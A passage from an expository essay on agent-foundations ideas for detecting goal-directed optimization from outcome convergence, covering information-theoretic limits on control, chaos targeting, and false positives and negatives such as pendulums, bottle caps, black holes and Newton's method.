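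In the leaky room, the thermostat needs at least 2.22 nats of information, which is also its score on Bostock's measure. The two values are equal because every fixed schedule shrinks gaps by the same factor in this room. They can differ in other systems because Bostock uses the schedule from one undisturbed run as the baseline, while Touchette and Lloyd use the best fixed action.

A controller can also waste information. Suppose the temperature and the thermometer's error both follow normal distributions with the same variance. A reading then carries half a bit of information about the temperature. A controller that corrects for the full reading replaces the room's deviation with the thermometer's error, so it removes no entropy. Correcting for only half the reading halves the variance and removes half a bit of entropy, the maximum possible under the theorem.

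Convergence requires more information when every available action amplifies differences. Touchette and Lloyd simulated the map rx(1 − x), a version of the earlier chaotic map 4x(1 − x) with an adjustable r. At r = 3.7825 the map has an unstable fixed point near 0.736, and runs wander chaotically around it. A method developed by Ott, Grebogi and Yorke can hold a run near such a point by slightly changing r whenever the run comes close. The controller held the run in place from step 50 to step 150, and the irregular motion returned as soon as control stopped.

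The Lyapunov exponent at this setting is about 0.41, so without feedback a narrow range of states becomes about 1.5 times wider at each step. To stop the range from growing, the controller needs at least 0.41 nats, or about 0.6 bits, of information per step. It therefore can't confine the state to a range narrower than about 1.5 times the precision of its measurements. The simulations, with about 10,000 runs each, all stayed within this limit and came close to it when the sensor's only fault was coarse rounding. Holding a run of the doubling map in place would take one bit per step. Steadiness is therefore much stronger evidence of sensing in an unstable system than in one that would settle by itself.

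The original theorem covers only a single action. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions analogous results for physical entropy when a controller acts repeatedly. Touchette and Lloyd also derive a version for continuous control that counts only new information, so a thermostat's second reading of an unchanged temperature adds nothing.

### Detecting sensing from outside

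An engineer can use the theorem to find out how much a controller with given sensors could achieve. Agent foundations researchers have used it in the opposite direction, to infer how much information a system must have from what it achieves. *Proof Explained*, a post on the theorem, shows that if a system removes more entropy than ΔH_open, the mutual information between its actions and the state must be at least as large as the excess. An observer needs to know the states before and after and what each possible action would do, but doesn't need to see the actions.

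The post illustrates this with a guessing game. The system starts as a string of five binary digits, and a player names a string. A correct guess changes the system to 00000, while a wrong one leaves it unchanged. A player who can't see the string can remove at most 1 bit, for example by naming 11111 when the system is equally likely to start at 11111 or 00000.

Suppose another player sees the first four digits and always guesses that the fifth is 1. If all 32 strings are equally likely, this player reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. That reduction of 2.17 bits is 1.17 more than a blind player could achieve, so an observer can infer that the player has at least 1.17 bits of information about the string, though the player actually has 4.

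Choosing different starting states can improve the estimate. If the system always starts at a string that ends in 1, the player always guesses correctly and removes all 4 bits of entropy, which implies at least 3 bits of information. In a harsher version of the game, a wrong guess replaces the string with a random one other than 00000. ΔH_open is then zero, so the same starting states imply the full 4 bits. For a perturbation test, this suggests choosing disturbances that the system handles well but that any fixed response would handle badly.

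The harsher game also shows why the baseline has to cover every starting distribution. Suppose the system is equally likely to start at either of two strings, neither of them 00000. A player who knows which one it is uses 1 bit of information to remove 1 bit of entropy. A blind player guesses wrong half the time, and the entropy rises by about 2.5 bits. Compared with the blind player, the informed one seems to gain about 3.5 bits from 1 bit of information, which would violate the theorem. The correct baseline is the blind player's best result over all starting distributions, which is zero and occurs when the system always starts at the same string. A tester who compares a controller with a blind one only on the controller's own starting distribution can therefore greatly overestimate how much the controller senses.

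### Information without a target

If outcomes converge more than any fixed action could make them, something is responding to the state. This is the best formal reason to treat convergence as evidence of control, although passive settling, as with the ball in the bowl, remains an objection.

However, the theorem doesn't identify a controller's target. Suppose the sensor in the leave-or-flip example is wrong every time. The controller then flips 0 and leaves 1 alone, so the system always ends at 1. The readings still share 1 bit with the state, and the entropy still falls by 1 bit, so by Touchette and Lloyd's criterion this controller is as good as the one that always reaches 0. An observer could easily see that the runs end at 1, but would be wrong to conclude that the designer wanted them to. Touchette and Lloyd note that control requires more than limiting entropy.

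Ashby deliberately derives his law without a target. In his first table, R faces three disturbances with three responses and can force any one of three outcomes. If the disturbances are equally likely, R removes log₂(3), or about 1.6 bits, whichever outcome it forces. Ashby then adds a separate controller that chooses R's target. In another table, with five disturbances and four responses, R can always produce outcome *a*, but can't always produce *b* and can never force *c*. R's success therefore depends heavily on the target, but the law's minimum number of outcomes doesn't.

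A system can also use information to drive runs apart. Suppose someone reverses the controller with the eight-band thermometer, so that it cools the room by 7.5 degrees when it should heat it by 7.5. It still receives 3 bits of information about the starting temperature. But rooms that start at 12 and 17 degrees end at 4.5 and 14.5, twice as far apart, and the range from the coldest room to the hottest grows from 40 degrees to 75. The entropy doesn't change, because the controller moves the eight bands apart without stretching any of them. So convergence beyond the open-loop limit is a sign that a system has information about the state, but a system can have that information without making outcomes converge.

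One remedy is to include the target in the measure. Touchette and Lloyd mention the distance between the system's final distribution and a target distribution as one alternative to entropy. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* discusses a related proposal by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, which converts a utility function into a target distribution that gives better outcomes higher probabilities. Maximizing expected utility is then equivalent to minimizing *cross-entropy*, the average of log₂(1 ÷ target probability) over the outcomes that occur.

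If the target distribution gives state 0 a probability of 99% and state 1 a probability of 1%, a controller that always reaches 0 has a cross-entropy of about 0.01 bits, and one that always reaches 1 has about 6.6 bits. Cross-entropy therefore distinguishes two controllers whose outcomes have the same entropy, but only for an observer who already knows the target. The size of the difference is also somewhat arbitrary, because doubling every utility doubles it without changing the preferences.

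## When do outcomes converge although nothing aims at them?

A controller that always resets a system to the same state makes outcomes converge without sensing anything. Many physical systems also converge without sensing, as when a ball comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl or heat spreads evenly through a metal bar. If nothing is steering these outcomes, they are false positives for the convergence test. Several authors have proposed extra conditions to exclude them, but each condition also excludes some system that has a target or fails to exclude one that doesn't.

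### Balls and pendulums

Suppose friction makes each swing of a pendulum a fifth narrower than the one before. After 20 swings, a pendulum released 30 degrees from the vertical swings only about 0.35 degrees to either side, and one released at 10 degrees swings about 0.12. Principia Cybernetica Web uses a pendulum to show how an attractor erases differences between starting positions. A push halfway through only delays when it comes to rest. The pendulum therefore meets the criteria of equifinality, plasticity and persistence. Flint counts the similar case of a ball in a valley as an optimizing system.

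*Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) suggests that, at least at first glance, one could say a damped oscillator, such as a pendulum, desires to come to rest and believes that damped oscillations are the most rational way to do so. This description predicts the right end state, but we don't need it. The blueprint explained the builders' work better than a list of movements because it covered every disturbance. Gravity and friction already explain why the pendulum comes to rest after any push, so its reaching the same end state by many routes gives us no reason to attribute a goal to it.

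Changing the surroundings can reveal a difference that moving the ball doesn't. If someone tilts the bowl, the ball settles at the new lowest point. If someone builds a ridge across the bowl, the ball may stop behind it, whereas Flint's robot would lift the ball over. But this difference is one of degree, because a simple thermostat also fails to hold its target in some surroundings. In the model room, a constant draught lowers the resting temperature from 20 degrees to 10.

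### Bottles and satellites

Filan also has a simpler example than the liver, a bottle lid, and gives much of the credit for it to the AI researcher Abram Demski. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan thinks the lid is just a rigid object that some optimizer designed, not an optimizer itself. But it would count as one if optimizing a quantity only meant making it much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random, because a secured lid keeps water in the bottle far more reliably than a loose lid or no lid.

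Flint excludes the capped bottle because its target set is no smaller than its basin. The water starts inside and stays inside, and a molecule that someone moves outside doesn't return. A commenter on his essay objected that he had chosen this basin. One could instead define the basin to include every arrangement of the water inside and outside the bottle, and fit a cap that lets molecules in but not out. In a sealed room, all the water would eventually collect in the bottle. If the bottle holds 1 litre and the room 1,000, each molecule ends up in a thousandth of the space where it could have started, a reduction of about 10 bits per molecule. Yet if the water starts inside, both caps only keep it there.

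Testers aren't free to choose the basin, because it contains *all* the starts that lead to the target. Krakovna and Kumar similarly define it in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* as the largest set of surroundings in which a pattern succeeds. The ordinary cap's basin contains only arrangements with the water already inside, while the one-way cap's basin includes arrangements with water anywhere in the room. The verdicts differ because the caps treat outside water differently, which a tester can discover by putting some water there. The one-way cap is also less passive than it sounds, because by Liouville's theorem it would have to put the differences between starting states somewhere else, for example by using power and giving off heat.

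Deciding what belongs to the system and what counts as a perturbation is harder. Flint says a satellite isn't an optimizing system because it doesn't return to its old orbit. The same commenter pointed out that drag from the upper atmosphere slows real satellites, so they eventually fall to the ground from a range of orbits. If drag is part of the system, the satellite converges on the ground much as the ball converges on the bottom of the valley. If the satellite has thrusters that correct its height, it converges on its orbit instead, and drag is the perturbation, although someone who takes wreckage on the ground as the target would call the thrusters the perturbation.

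One satellite can fit all these descriptions. Suppose its thrusters have enough fuel for ten years. After five years, runs with different small pushes are all back at the planned height. After a few centuries, they may all be on the ground. The engineers wanted only the first outcome, but each passes the convergence test over some time span.

### Variables that do nothing

Adding variables can also produce a false positive. Another commenter on Flint's essay imagined dummy variables that reset to zero after every step. If we add ten of these to the model room, each with 1,024 possible values, the basin becomes 2¹⁰⁰ times larger but the target stays the same size. The ratio between them rises from 5.3 bits to 105.3, even though the thermostat works no better. With the same ten variables, even the doubling map has a target 2¹⁰⁰ times smaller than its basin.

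This trick does not change some measures. The room's basin stability remains 1 and its largest Lyapunov exponent remains −0.105, because the dummy variables only add directions in which gaps vanish immediately. The trick is mainly a problem when comparing the target's size to the basin's, as Flint's definition requires.

The commenter suggested using Occam's razor to choose the variables by preferring the simplest adequate description. This would exclude variables that someone invents just to improve a score. But observers may disagree about which description is simplest, and some trivial variables are real, such as a 64-bit number that a program repeatedly sets to zero. That program scores 64 bits, although its task isn't difficult in any ordinary sense.

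In the Game of Life, empty space can serve as dummy variables. Krakovna and Kumar call a pattern robust for a target if it reaches the target in all of a chosen set of surroundings. They compare a bottle cap to a *block*, a square of four live cells that doesn't change. Their version of the ball in a valley is an *eater*, which destroys gliders that run into it and ends up alone on the board.

They originally counted the empty board as an optimizing system too, because it becomes empty again after someone adds a few live cells. A live cell survives only if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive only if it has exactly three. Any board with at most two live cells is therefore empty one step later. A 10-by-10 grid has 5,051 such boards, including the empty one, so the basin is at least 5,051 times the size of the target, a ratio of about 12 bits. On a 1,000-by-1,000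 grid, the ratio is at least almost 39 bits.

Krakovna and Kumar withdrew the example when they realized that any finite pattern would pass. A stray cell far from a block dies and leaves the block as it was, so the block recovers from this disturbance just as well as the empty board. A commenter replied that the result was acceptable, and compared it to a universe in which two distant planets are about to collide whatever people do on Earth. The commenter proposed splitting such a universe into parts that don't affect each other and judging each part separately. Cells that die elsewhere would then not count in the block's favor, but the empty patch where they die would still pass.

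### Small targets and large ones

Flint relies on the relative size of the target to exclude the universe's drift toward disorder. But the size of a target depends on which differences we count. One commenter asked about a metal bar, which tends toward a uniform temperature from almost any starting distribution of heat. Suppose we insulate the bar and describe it by the temperatures of ten segments, each a whole number of degrees from 0 to 100. Only 101 of the 101¹⁰ possible descriptions are uniform, so the target is about 60 bits smaller than the basin. If we count arrangements of atoms instead, nearly all those with a given total energy look uniform, so the difference is close to zero bits.

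The requirement is also biased against systems whose goal is to avoid something. Suppose a thermostat turns on the heating only when the room falls below 5 degrees, to keep the pipes from freezing. If the room can start anywhere from 0 to 40 degrees, the target is 35 degrees wide and the ratio is about 0.19 bits. This thermostat scores far below the metal bar, even though it responds to the temperature and its makers had a definite purpose.

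A galaxy with a black hole can meet the requirement even though nothing aims at the outcome. A commenter credited Kumar with an example in which someone adds a large black hole to the middle of a galaxy, which raises the question of whether the galaxy is now optimizing for a really big black hole. Distant stars could go on orbiting it, so the basin is smaller than the example suggests. But infalling gas will usually still fall in after a slight push, and the region where it ends up is tiny compared with the region where it could have started. Here too the result depends on what one counts, since physicists assign black holes enormous entropies, meaning that a great many microscopic states correspond to the same outward appearance.

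Flint replied that this does qualify as an optimizing system, as does a large planet that gradually absorbs smaller ones. He compared the black hole to a ball rolling down a hill, since it doesn't seem alive or respond meaningfully to obstacles.

### Nagel's independence condition

Nagel wanted his "orthogonality" condition, which Okasha calls "somewhat obscure", to exclude the marble in the bowl and other results of simple physical laws. It requires the disturbed variable and the compensating variable to be independent, so that physical law alone allows any combination of their values. In a cold room the heater can be on or off, and only the thermostat's wiring links it to the temperature. For a marble at a given point in a bowl, gravity and the slope allow only one force toward the bottom.

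This is much like the rule of freezing only what an experimenter could set separately, under which the bowl scored zero on Bostock's measure. It has the same weakness. The block of stone has no target, but it meets Nagel's condition as a regulator of air temperature because it can be at any temperature whatever the temperature of the air.

The condition can also exclude a device designed to regulate temperature. Some electric heaters use a material whose resistance rises steeply as it warms, so they produce less heat when they are hot. At a given voltage, the material's temperature determines its heat output, just as the marble's position determines the force on it. Such a heater fails the condition, although one that does the same job with a separate sensor and switch could pass.

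The result even depends on which variable one calls compensating. A pendulum fails if that variable is the restoring force, because the force depends on the pendulum's position. It passes if the variable is velocity, because the pendulum can swing through any given position at any speed. Nagel's condition therefore needs a further rule for choosing the variables. The obvious rule, to choose the ones that the system uses to pursue its goal, assumes that the system has a goal, which is what the test was meant to find out.

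### Far from equilibrium

Heylighen instead requires a goal to be an attractor far from equilibrium. A system at equilibrium needs no flow of energy or matter to stay as it is. The ball at rest, the stopped pendulum and the evenly warm bar are all at equilibrium, so by this criterion they haven't reached goals. The criterion also avoids implying that every animal aims to die. According to *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation*, an organism's only true equilibrium is death, an attractor from which it can't escape, so death would count as a goal if every attractor did.

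However, many systems without goals also depend on a flow of energy or matter. The open water tank stays at 100 litres only while the tap is running. A table-tennis ball hovering in the upward stream from a hairdryer returns to its place after a small push, and drops when someone turns the dryer off. The hovering ball is far from equilibrium but, like a ball in a bowl, does not aim at its position.

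*Contextual emergence of intentionality* describes a more elaborate example, a fluid heated from below. When the temperature difference is small, heat passes through the fluid by conduction. Above a critical difference, the fluid begins to circulate in regular rolls. The paper says that such a system responds in the "most optimal way" to remove the difference. But the temperature difference and the physics of the fluid explain the rolls completely, so requiring a system to be far from equilibrium doesn't exclude cases that follow from simple physical laws.

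The restriction also excludes simulated creatures whose rules include no energy. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* raises this objection using Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life whose moving patterns can recover their shape after damage. These patterns satisfy many of the classic criteria for goal-directedness. Heylighen could answer that the computer running Lenia is itself far from equilibrium. But the computer would draw power for an empty grid too, so its power supply can't explain why a Lenia creature has a goal and an empty grid doesn't.

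The same paper suggests placing everything, from a ball in a bowl to a human being, on one spectrum by the complexity of its attractors. It gives no formula for this and leaves open whether the shape of a basin contains enough information for one. If it doesn't, two systems could have identical basins even though it is much more reasonable to attribute a goal to one than to the other, as seems to be the case with the thermostat and the ball in thick syrup.

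*A Matter of Time* connects goals more closely to life, describing goal-directedness as the tendency of an autonomous organization to maintain or restore the conditions it needs to survive. It contrasts this with a machine whose designer specifies the goal. This account excludes the hovering ball, which has no organization to maintain. But it also treats the goals of thermostats and torpedoes as belonging to their designers, although cyberneticists developed the idea of goal-directedness for such machines and used them as standard examples.

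### Learning and looking inside

Kosoy requires an agent to be able to learn which of many possible worlds it is in, which is a stronger condition than returning to a target. Suppose a plumber may have swapped the heating and cooling pipes in the model room. If they were swapped, an ordinary thermostat would behave like the one wired backwards, and a room that started at 15 degrees would be at about −13.6 after 20 steps. A controller that could learn might begin by calling for half a degree of heat. If the room cooled to 14.5 instead, the controller would reverse its commands and bring the room to about 19.3 degrees over the next 20 steps.

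A test for this kind of learning has to vary how a system's actions affect the world, as well as the system's starting state. Balls, bottle caps and black holes would all fail it, but so would the model thermostat, the target-seeking torpedo and Flint's program for the square root of two. Kosoy wouldn't consider it a mistake to exclude them, since she is trying to distinguish agents from other optimizing systems. But her requirement is a poor way to fix a test of targeting, because a system can steer toward a fixed target without learning anything.

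Success in many worlds isn't enough to show learning, either. A ball rolls toward a low point in whatever bowl it is in, without any advance information about the bowl. Requiring that the system's response to the same situation improve with experience wouldn't exclude a stream, because water running down a hillside deepens its channel, so later water drains faster. Excluding the stream would take a more precise definition of learning.

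Filan prefers to define optimization by the algorithm a system carries out, so that one could recognize an optimizer without running it. He counts gradient ascent as optimization because he can tell that each iteration improves its objective a little. But a ball in thick syrup also gets a little lower at every step, by essentially the same rule, so one would still have to explain why the program carries out an algorithm and the ball doesn't.

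A commenter on Filan's post proposed three ingredients for optimization: some awareness of a system's state, at least two possible actions that affect it, and a connection between the awareness and the actions that tends to increase an objective. The bottle cap senses nothing and has only one option. The liver senses the blood but not the bank account. Bubbles rising toward lower pressure are less clear, because they qualify if moving another way counts as an "option", and the commenter was content to leave that fuzzy. In a later review of his post, Filan said that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed the kind of definition he wanted.

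### Accepting attractors as optimizers

One can also count these systems as optimizers. Flint accepted the black hole as one, though he admitted that his definition doesn't yet define agency very well. *Defining optimization*, from the Dovetail research group, also counts attractors as optimizers and treats agents as the more interesting class.

There is a good case for this choice. Attractors have an exact definition, and Flint can still rank systems by robustness, which puts the ball well below the robot that pushes it. The choice also makes the theory depend less on intuitions about which things have goals. Okasha points out that Mayr and Nagel both assumed they already knew which processes were goal-directed, apart from a few problem cases, and tested their definitions against those judgments. He doubts that this assumption is justified. If he is right, the intuition that a ball in a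 bowl has no goal is a weak reason to complicate the definition.

If the ball counts as an optimizer, convergence no longer implies a target in the sense that made the test attractive. When a system reaches a region *because* it is that region, we can expect it to cope with some obstacles that nobody has tried yet. For example, we expect builders to find another route if a fallen tree blocks the road to the site. Calling the ball an optimizer gives us no such expectation, since it means only that the ball reaches the bottom from the starting points in its basin. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach similarly argues that goals, as we usually understand them, have qualities that attractor states lack, and he asks what a system needs to represent, choose, commit to and pursue goals.

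Convergence is only weak evidence of targeting where passive settling is common. Trying more starting positions doesn't strengthen that evidence if passive systems settle to the same outcome from those positions too. A better test uses disturbances that are hard to absorb passively, such as a ridge across a bowl that keeps a ball from rolling to the bottom.

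## When do outcomes diverge although something aims at them?

If someone swaps the blueprint on a building site, the builders still aim at a target, but they build a different house. Such cases are false negatives for the convergence test, because something aims at the outcome and yet the perturbed runs don't end closer together. In most of them, the outcomes do converge if one compares a different variable, but a tester may have to know the goal already to choose that variable.

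### Turning the dial

In the model thermostat, a one-degree change in the room's starting temperature shrinks to a gap of 0.12 degrees after 20 steps, whereas a one-degree turn of the dial opens a gap of 0.88 degrees. The two gaps add up to one degree because the final temperature is a weighted average of the starting temperature (12%) and the set point (88%). A stronger thermostat, which removes a fifth of the error at each step, would reduce the first gap to about 0.01 degrees and increase the second to 0.99. Improving a thermostat's ability to suppress changes in temperature therefore also makes the final temperature more sensitive to the dial. Whether outcomes converge depends on both the system and the kind of perturbation.

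A perturbation to the target can change the outcome much more than its physical size suggests. Suppose a digital thermostat stores its set point in °C as a six-digit binary number, so that 20 is 010100. Changing one digit could turn the set point into 21, 4 or 52. The three changes are about equally small physically, but the last two would make the room too cold or too hot to live in.

One reply is to compare the error (the temperature minus the set point) instead of the temperature. Turning the dial up by one degree immediately changes the error by one degree, but only 0.12 degrees of that change remain after 20 steps. With this measure, the outcomes converge under both perturbations, but the tester can use it only if they know that the dial sets the goal.

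Experiments on the room alone may not reveal that the dial sets a goal and the weather is a disturbance. When it is 10 degrees outdoors, the leaky room settles at about 16.7 degrees. Raising the dial by one degree warms the room by two thirds of a degree, and one degree more outdoors warms it by one third. The two changes differ only in the size of their effect, and if the leak were stronger than the thermostat, the weather would have the larger effect.

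### The off switch

The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a related problem in a discussion with Flint. A tiny perturbation can stop a highly optimizing system from optimizing at all, as when someone flicks a switch to turn off an advanced AI. The same is true of the thermostat. Opening a window for a minute removes a lot of heat but makes no lasting difference, while pressing the off switch moves only a few grams of plastic but permanently stops the thermostat from regulating the temperature. Ngo concluded that one can't measure the size of perturbations in an interesting way without already knowing which parts of the system do the optimizing.

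A tester could avoid this by weighting perturbations by their probability, as Altair prefers. Suppose a robot's memory holds 8 billion bits, a million of which are critical. If faults strike bits at random, one fault in 8,000 disables the robot. The tester can estimate this rate by flipping random bits in many copies of the robot, without knowing which bits matter or why.

This deals with accidents but not deliberate interference. People who want to stop a robot look for its off switch, so the probability that they press it depends little on how small a part of the robot it is. A robot could survive nearly every random fault and still be easy for a child to turn off. Including such people in the test requires knowing what they would attack, so Ngo's objection applies again.

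Ngo preferred to define optimization by the computation a system performs rather than by its outcomes. As a first attempt, he suggested counting an agent as an optimizer if it plans toward a goal using abstractions. He acknowledged that this excludes evolution and would probably need broadening, but he thought a vague definition that was roughly right was better than a precise one that was wrong.

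### Aiming with a small push

A controller can use amplification to reach a target, although the strong form of the claim treats targeting and amplification as separate. In a chaotic system a small push eventually makes a large difference, so a controller with a good model of the system can choose a push that leads to the target. *Using chaos to direct trajectories to targets* (Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues, 1990) introduced a method that does this with only one small change to an adjustable parameter.

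*Controlling Chaos, Targeting, and Transport* (Bollt, 1995) works through an example with the map rx(1 − x). The run starts at 0.4 and the target is 0.8. The parameter r is normally 3.9, but the controller may set it anywhere from 3.8 to 4 for the first step, which takes the run to between 0.912 and 0.96. With r back at 3.9, the map stretches this range to about 0.15–0.31 after the second step and 0.50–0.84 after the third. The last range includes the target, so some first setting of r must lead to it, and that setting is about 3.832. If r had stayed at 3.9, the run would have been at about 0.70 after the third step.

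The method is fast because the range of reachable states grows exponentially. In the doubling map, pushes of up to a millionth can steer the state to any point of the interval in 20 steps. The model room shrinks differences, so an early push has to be larger than its intended effect. Making the room one degree warmer after 20 steps takes an initial push of about 8.2 degrees. *The control of chaos* (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000) makes the same contrast in general terms, stating that in systems without chaos the perturbations must usually be about as large as the motion one wants to change.

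Targeting can greatly reduce the number of steps needed to reach a chosen point. In *Easy-to-implement method to target nonlinear systems* (Baptista and Caldas, 1998), an undisturbed run of the Hénon map took 5,039 steps to come within 0.001 of such a point. The 1990 method had needed 12 steps between the same two points in a rescaled version of the map. Baptista and Caldas needed 7, even though they used only three values of the parameter, 1.39, 1.40 and 1.41. Kostelich, Grebogi and colleagues (1993) extended targeting to a four-dimensional model of a mechanical system and reached a small target in about 35 steps, compared with roughly 10¹¹ for an unguided run.

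Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues (1992) reported the first experimental verification of the method in *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories*. According to Bollt, in a laboratory experiment with a magnetoelastic ribbon (a strip whose stiffness varies), the method reduced the typical time to reach a target from 500 steps to an average of 20.

Whether such a controller passes the convergence test depends on when the tester interferes. If the run starts at 0.39 instead of 0.4, the controller can set r to about 3.866 and still reach 0.8, so outcomes converge. But if something nudges the original run by 0.001 after the controller has made its single push, the map amplifies the nudge and the run misses the target by about 0.0055. The tester would then find divergence even though the controller chose its push to reach 0.8. The striking snake has the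 same limitation in a milder form, because the frog's movement during the strike isn't amplified.

After the nudge, the controller can aim again and bring the run back to 0.8 by setting r to about 3.945 for the second step. Bollt points out that retargeting at every step lets the method cope with noise and small model errors. Chaos therefore doesn't prevent convergence if the controller keeps observing the run and can adjust it enough. The false negative comes from using open-loop control in a system that amplifies errors.

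Finding the right push is itself a difficult search. Richter treats how far the run misses the target as a landscape over all the allowed pushes, and finds it rugged and fractal. The doubling map gives a sense of why. If pushes can be as large as a thousandth, the final position sweeps across the whole interval more than 1,000 times as the push increases. More than 1,000 different pushes therefore hit the target exactly, but to land within 0.01 of it, a push must match one of them to within about a hundred-millionth of the interval's length.

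### A spacecraft and a comet

A well-known practical example is the spacecraft ISEE-3, which NASA launched in 1978. Brandt's *The International Cometary Explorer (ICE) Mission to Comets Giacobini-Zinner and Halley* recounts that it monitored the solar wind for four years from an orbit around L1, a point between the Earth and the Sun where a spacecraft can keep pace with the Earth. According to daviddarling.info's *ICE (International Cometary Explorer)*, controllers began a series of 15 small burns on 10 June 1982 that used the gravitational instability near such points. HyperPhysics' *Comet Giacobini-Zinner* reports 37 manoeuvres and five flybys of the Moon, one within 120 kilometres of its surface. The spacecraft met Comet Giacobini-Zinner in September 1985, about 70 million kilometres from the Earth.

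The ISEE-3/ICE mission was a less dramatic case of chaotic control than popular accounts suggest. Both Bollt and daviddarling.info describe fuel as very scarce, but Drew Ex Machina's *ICE* (2015) reports that three quarters of the original 91 kilograms remained after the primary mission. *Trajectories and orbital maneuvers for the ISEE-3/ICE comet mission* (1985) attributes the route to engine burns, lunar flybys and the Sun's gravity. The mission shows that engineers can exploit instability, but it took place before Shinbrot and colleagues published their algorithm in 1990. Bollt later applied his own targeting method to a simplified model of the Earth and Moon, and found a route to the Moon that required 38% less change in speed from the engines than the standard one.

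The convergence test gives different results for the spacecraft alone and for the whole mission. A close flyby magnifies small errors, so a slight push to the spacecraft beforehand would have sent it far off course if nobody had responded. But The Christian Science Monitor's *NASA craft to rendezvous with a comet* reports that controllers were still adjusting the orbit as the encounter approached. If we include them in the system, as Flint's approach requires, runs with different small pushes should all end near the comet. A tester could discover this without knowing the destination, but only by comparing the runs around the date of the encounter.

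### Several acceptable ends

Some systems accept any of several outcomes, and a small disturbance can change which one they reach. Newton's method for solving equations is an example. To solve z³ = 1, it starts from a guess z and repeatedly replaces it with

z − (z³ − 1) ÷ (3z²).

In the complex numbers, which one can picture as points on a plane, the equation has three solutions, or roots. They are 1 and −0.5 ± 0.866i, where i is the square root of −1, and each is about 1.73 from the other two. Almost every starting point leads to one of them.

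The basins of the three roots have fractal boundaries, where ever finer patches of each basin lie between patches of the others. The start −0.8 leads to 1, but −0.8 + 0.01i leads to −0.5 + 0.866i, and −0.8 − 0.01i leads to the third root. The outcomes differ because the first step takes all three starts to within about 0.025 of zero, and the division by z² in the second step then sends them hundreds or even thousands of units away in different directions. Each then moves back toward the root nearest to that direction.

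Outcomes can also diverge in practical optimization. Van Turnhout and Bociort (2007), in *Predictability and unpredictability in optical system optimization*, studied algorithms for designing lenses and found that very similar starting designs could lead to different final ones. The sets of starting designs that led to each final design formed a fractal pattern, which they traced to the algorithms' large jumps. More damping, which restrains the jumps, removed the pattern but made the algorithms somewhat slower.

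Damping doesn't remove the boundaries between basins. If Newton's method took extremely small steps, each root's basin would be a simple wedge covering a third of the plane. Starting points just above and just below −0.8 would still lead to different roots, because they lie on opposite sides of a boundary. Any system with more than one separate end state has such a boundary, though small perturbations don't change the outcome for starting points far from it.

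A fractal boundary can also help a controller when only one of the ends is acceptable. Boccaletti and colleagues explain that pushes of size ε can change the outcome for a share of starts that scales as ε if the boundary is smooth and as εᵃ, with a less than 1, if it is fractal. In their example a is about 0.2, so halving the push size reduces this share by only about 13%. The system had two attractors, and about half of the starts reached the desired one without help. Small adjustments to a parameter raised that share to about 70%.

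Flint's definition easily covers Newton's method, because his target set can have several members. One can also compare z³, which is 1 at every root, instead of z. A tester doesn't need to know the equation to choose this variable. After trying a few hundred starts, the tester would see the outcomes gather at three points and could treat those points as the target set. This method works less well when many ends are acceptable. If builders are told to build any house that a family of four could live in, the houses might vary so much that only someone who knew the instructions would see what they had in common. Training runs of neural networks can similarly end with very different weights.

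Comparing sets of outcomes also makes the test easier to pass. Runs of the Lorenz system separate exponentially, with a largest Lyapunov exponent of about 0.9, but they too end up in a small set. A test that allows Newton's method to diverge within its target set must allow the Lorenz system to do the same within its small set.

### Goals without a destination

Ngo asked Flint about someone who wants to travel as fast as possible. No set of states could be this person's target, because they will try to go faster from whatever state they are in. Flint had already noticed the same feature in Filan's example of a person earning money, whose bank balance has no upper limit.

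Outcomes can diverge when the goal is open-ended. If two savers reinvest everything at 5% a year and one starts with £100 more, the gap between them grows to about £265 after 20 years. The gap stays the same as a proportion of their savings, so the outcomes don't converge in relative terms either.

The general reason is that a system already doing its best can't compensate for a disturbance by doing more, much as Bostock's thermostat scored zero at full power. Suppose a driver is accelerating as hard as the car allows when a gust of wind slows the car by 2 metres per second. The driver can't make up the lost speed, because the car has no power in reserve. A driver who only wanted to reach 20 metres per second could make it up by accelerating for slightly longer.

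When such a system does converge, the outcome may not be its target. Air resistance might eventually hold the car to 200 kilometres per hour, and perturbed runs would then converge on that speed. A tester could mistake it for the target, although the driver would rather go 300.

Ngo proposed replacing the target set with a utility function and asking whether the system keeps increasing its utility despite perturbations. Flint replied that every system would then be an optimizing system, because some preference ordering fits any system's behaviour. Ngo doubted this and described a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe, where nothing happens, even after someone moves the rock out of the box. Flint agreed that only a constant utility function describes the rock, and that this should count as zero optimization, just as a target set as large as the basin does.

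Flint's objection also fails for anything that returns to an earlier state, such as an idealized planet in orbit. If each state in the orbit ranked above the one before it, the starting state would have to rank above itself. But his objection holds for any deterministic system that never repeats a state, because one can rank each state above all the states that lead to it. The ranking can be a natural one, such as ranking the states of a lump of radioactive ore by the number of decayed atoms. The ore steadily rises in this ranking, and it keeps rising if someone adds fresh ore.

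Flint considered accepting only orderings with a compact description, but thought this "quite dicey". This requirement wouldn't exclude the ore, whose ordering takes one sentence to state, or an ordering by entropy, which nearly every closed physical system moves up. Flint suggested that an ordering by entropy should earn very little credit, since the vast majority of configurations have almost the same high entropy, and asked whether anyone knew a suitable measure.

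Yudkowsky's measure is a plausible candidate. About half of all configurations are at least as disordered as a typical one, so reaching a typical one scores only about 1 bit. But a traveller scores more bits the faster they go, even without a final destination. The drawback is that the measure doesn't account for whether a system gets "back on track" after a push, which is the problem that led Flint to robustness.

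A tester can compare a driver's speed with a frozen baseline, in which the driver repeats the steering from an undisturbed trip. If someone closes a road, the baseline driver stops at the barrier, while a driver who responds finds a detour and loses a few minutes. Responding reduces the loss, even though neither trip converges on a particular speed. The tester still has to choose to measure speed rather than, say, fuel consumption, which the detour may increase.

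### Answers in one step

Another commenter objected mainly that Flint's definition requires time, since the system must start outside the target set and end inside it. Some solvers don't approach the answer gradually. The commenter's example was a program that finds a formula for a function's slope and solves directly for the point where the slope is zero. To minimize x² − 6x, it finds the slope 2x − 6, sets this to zero and outputs 3.

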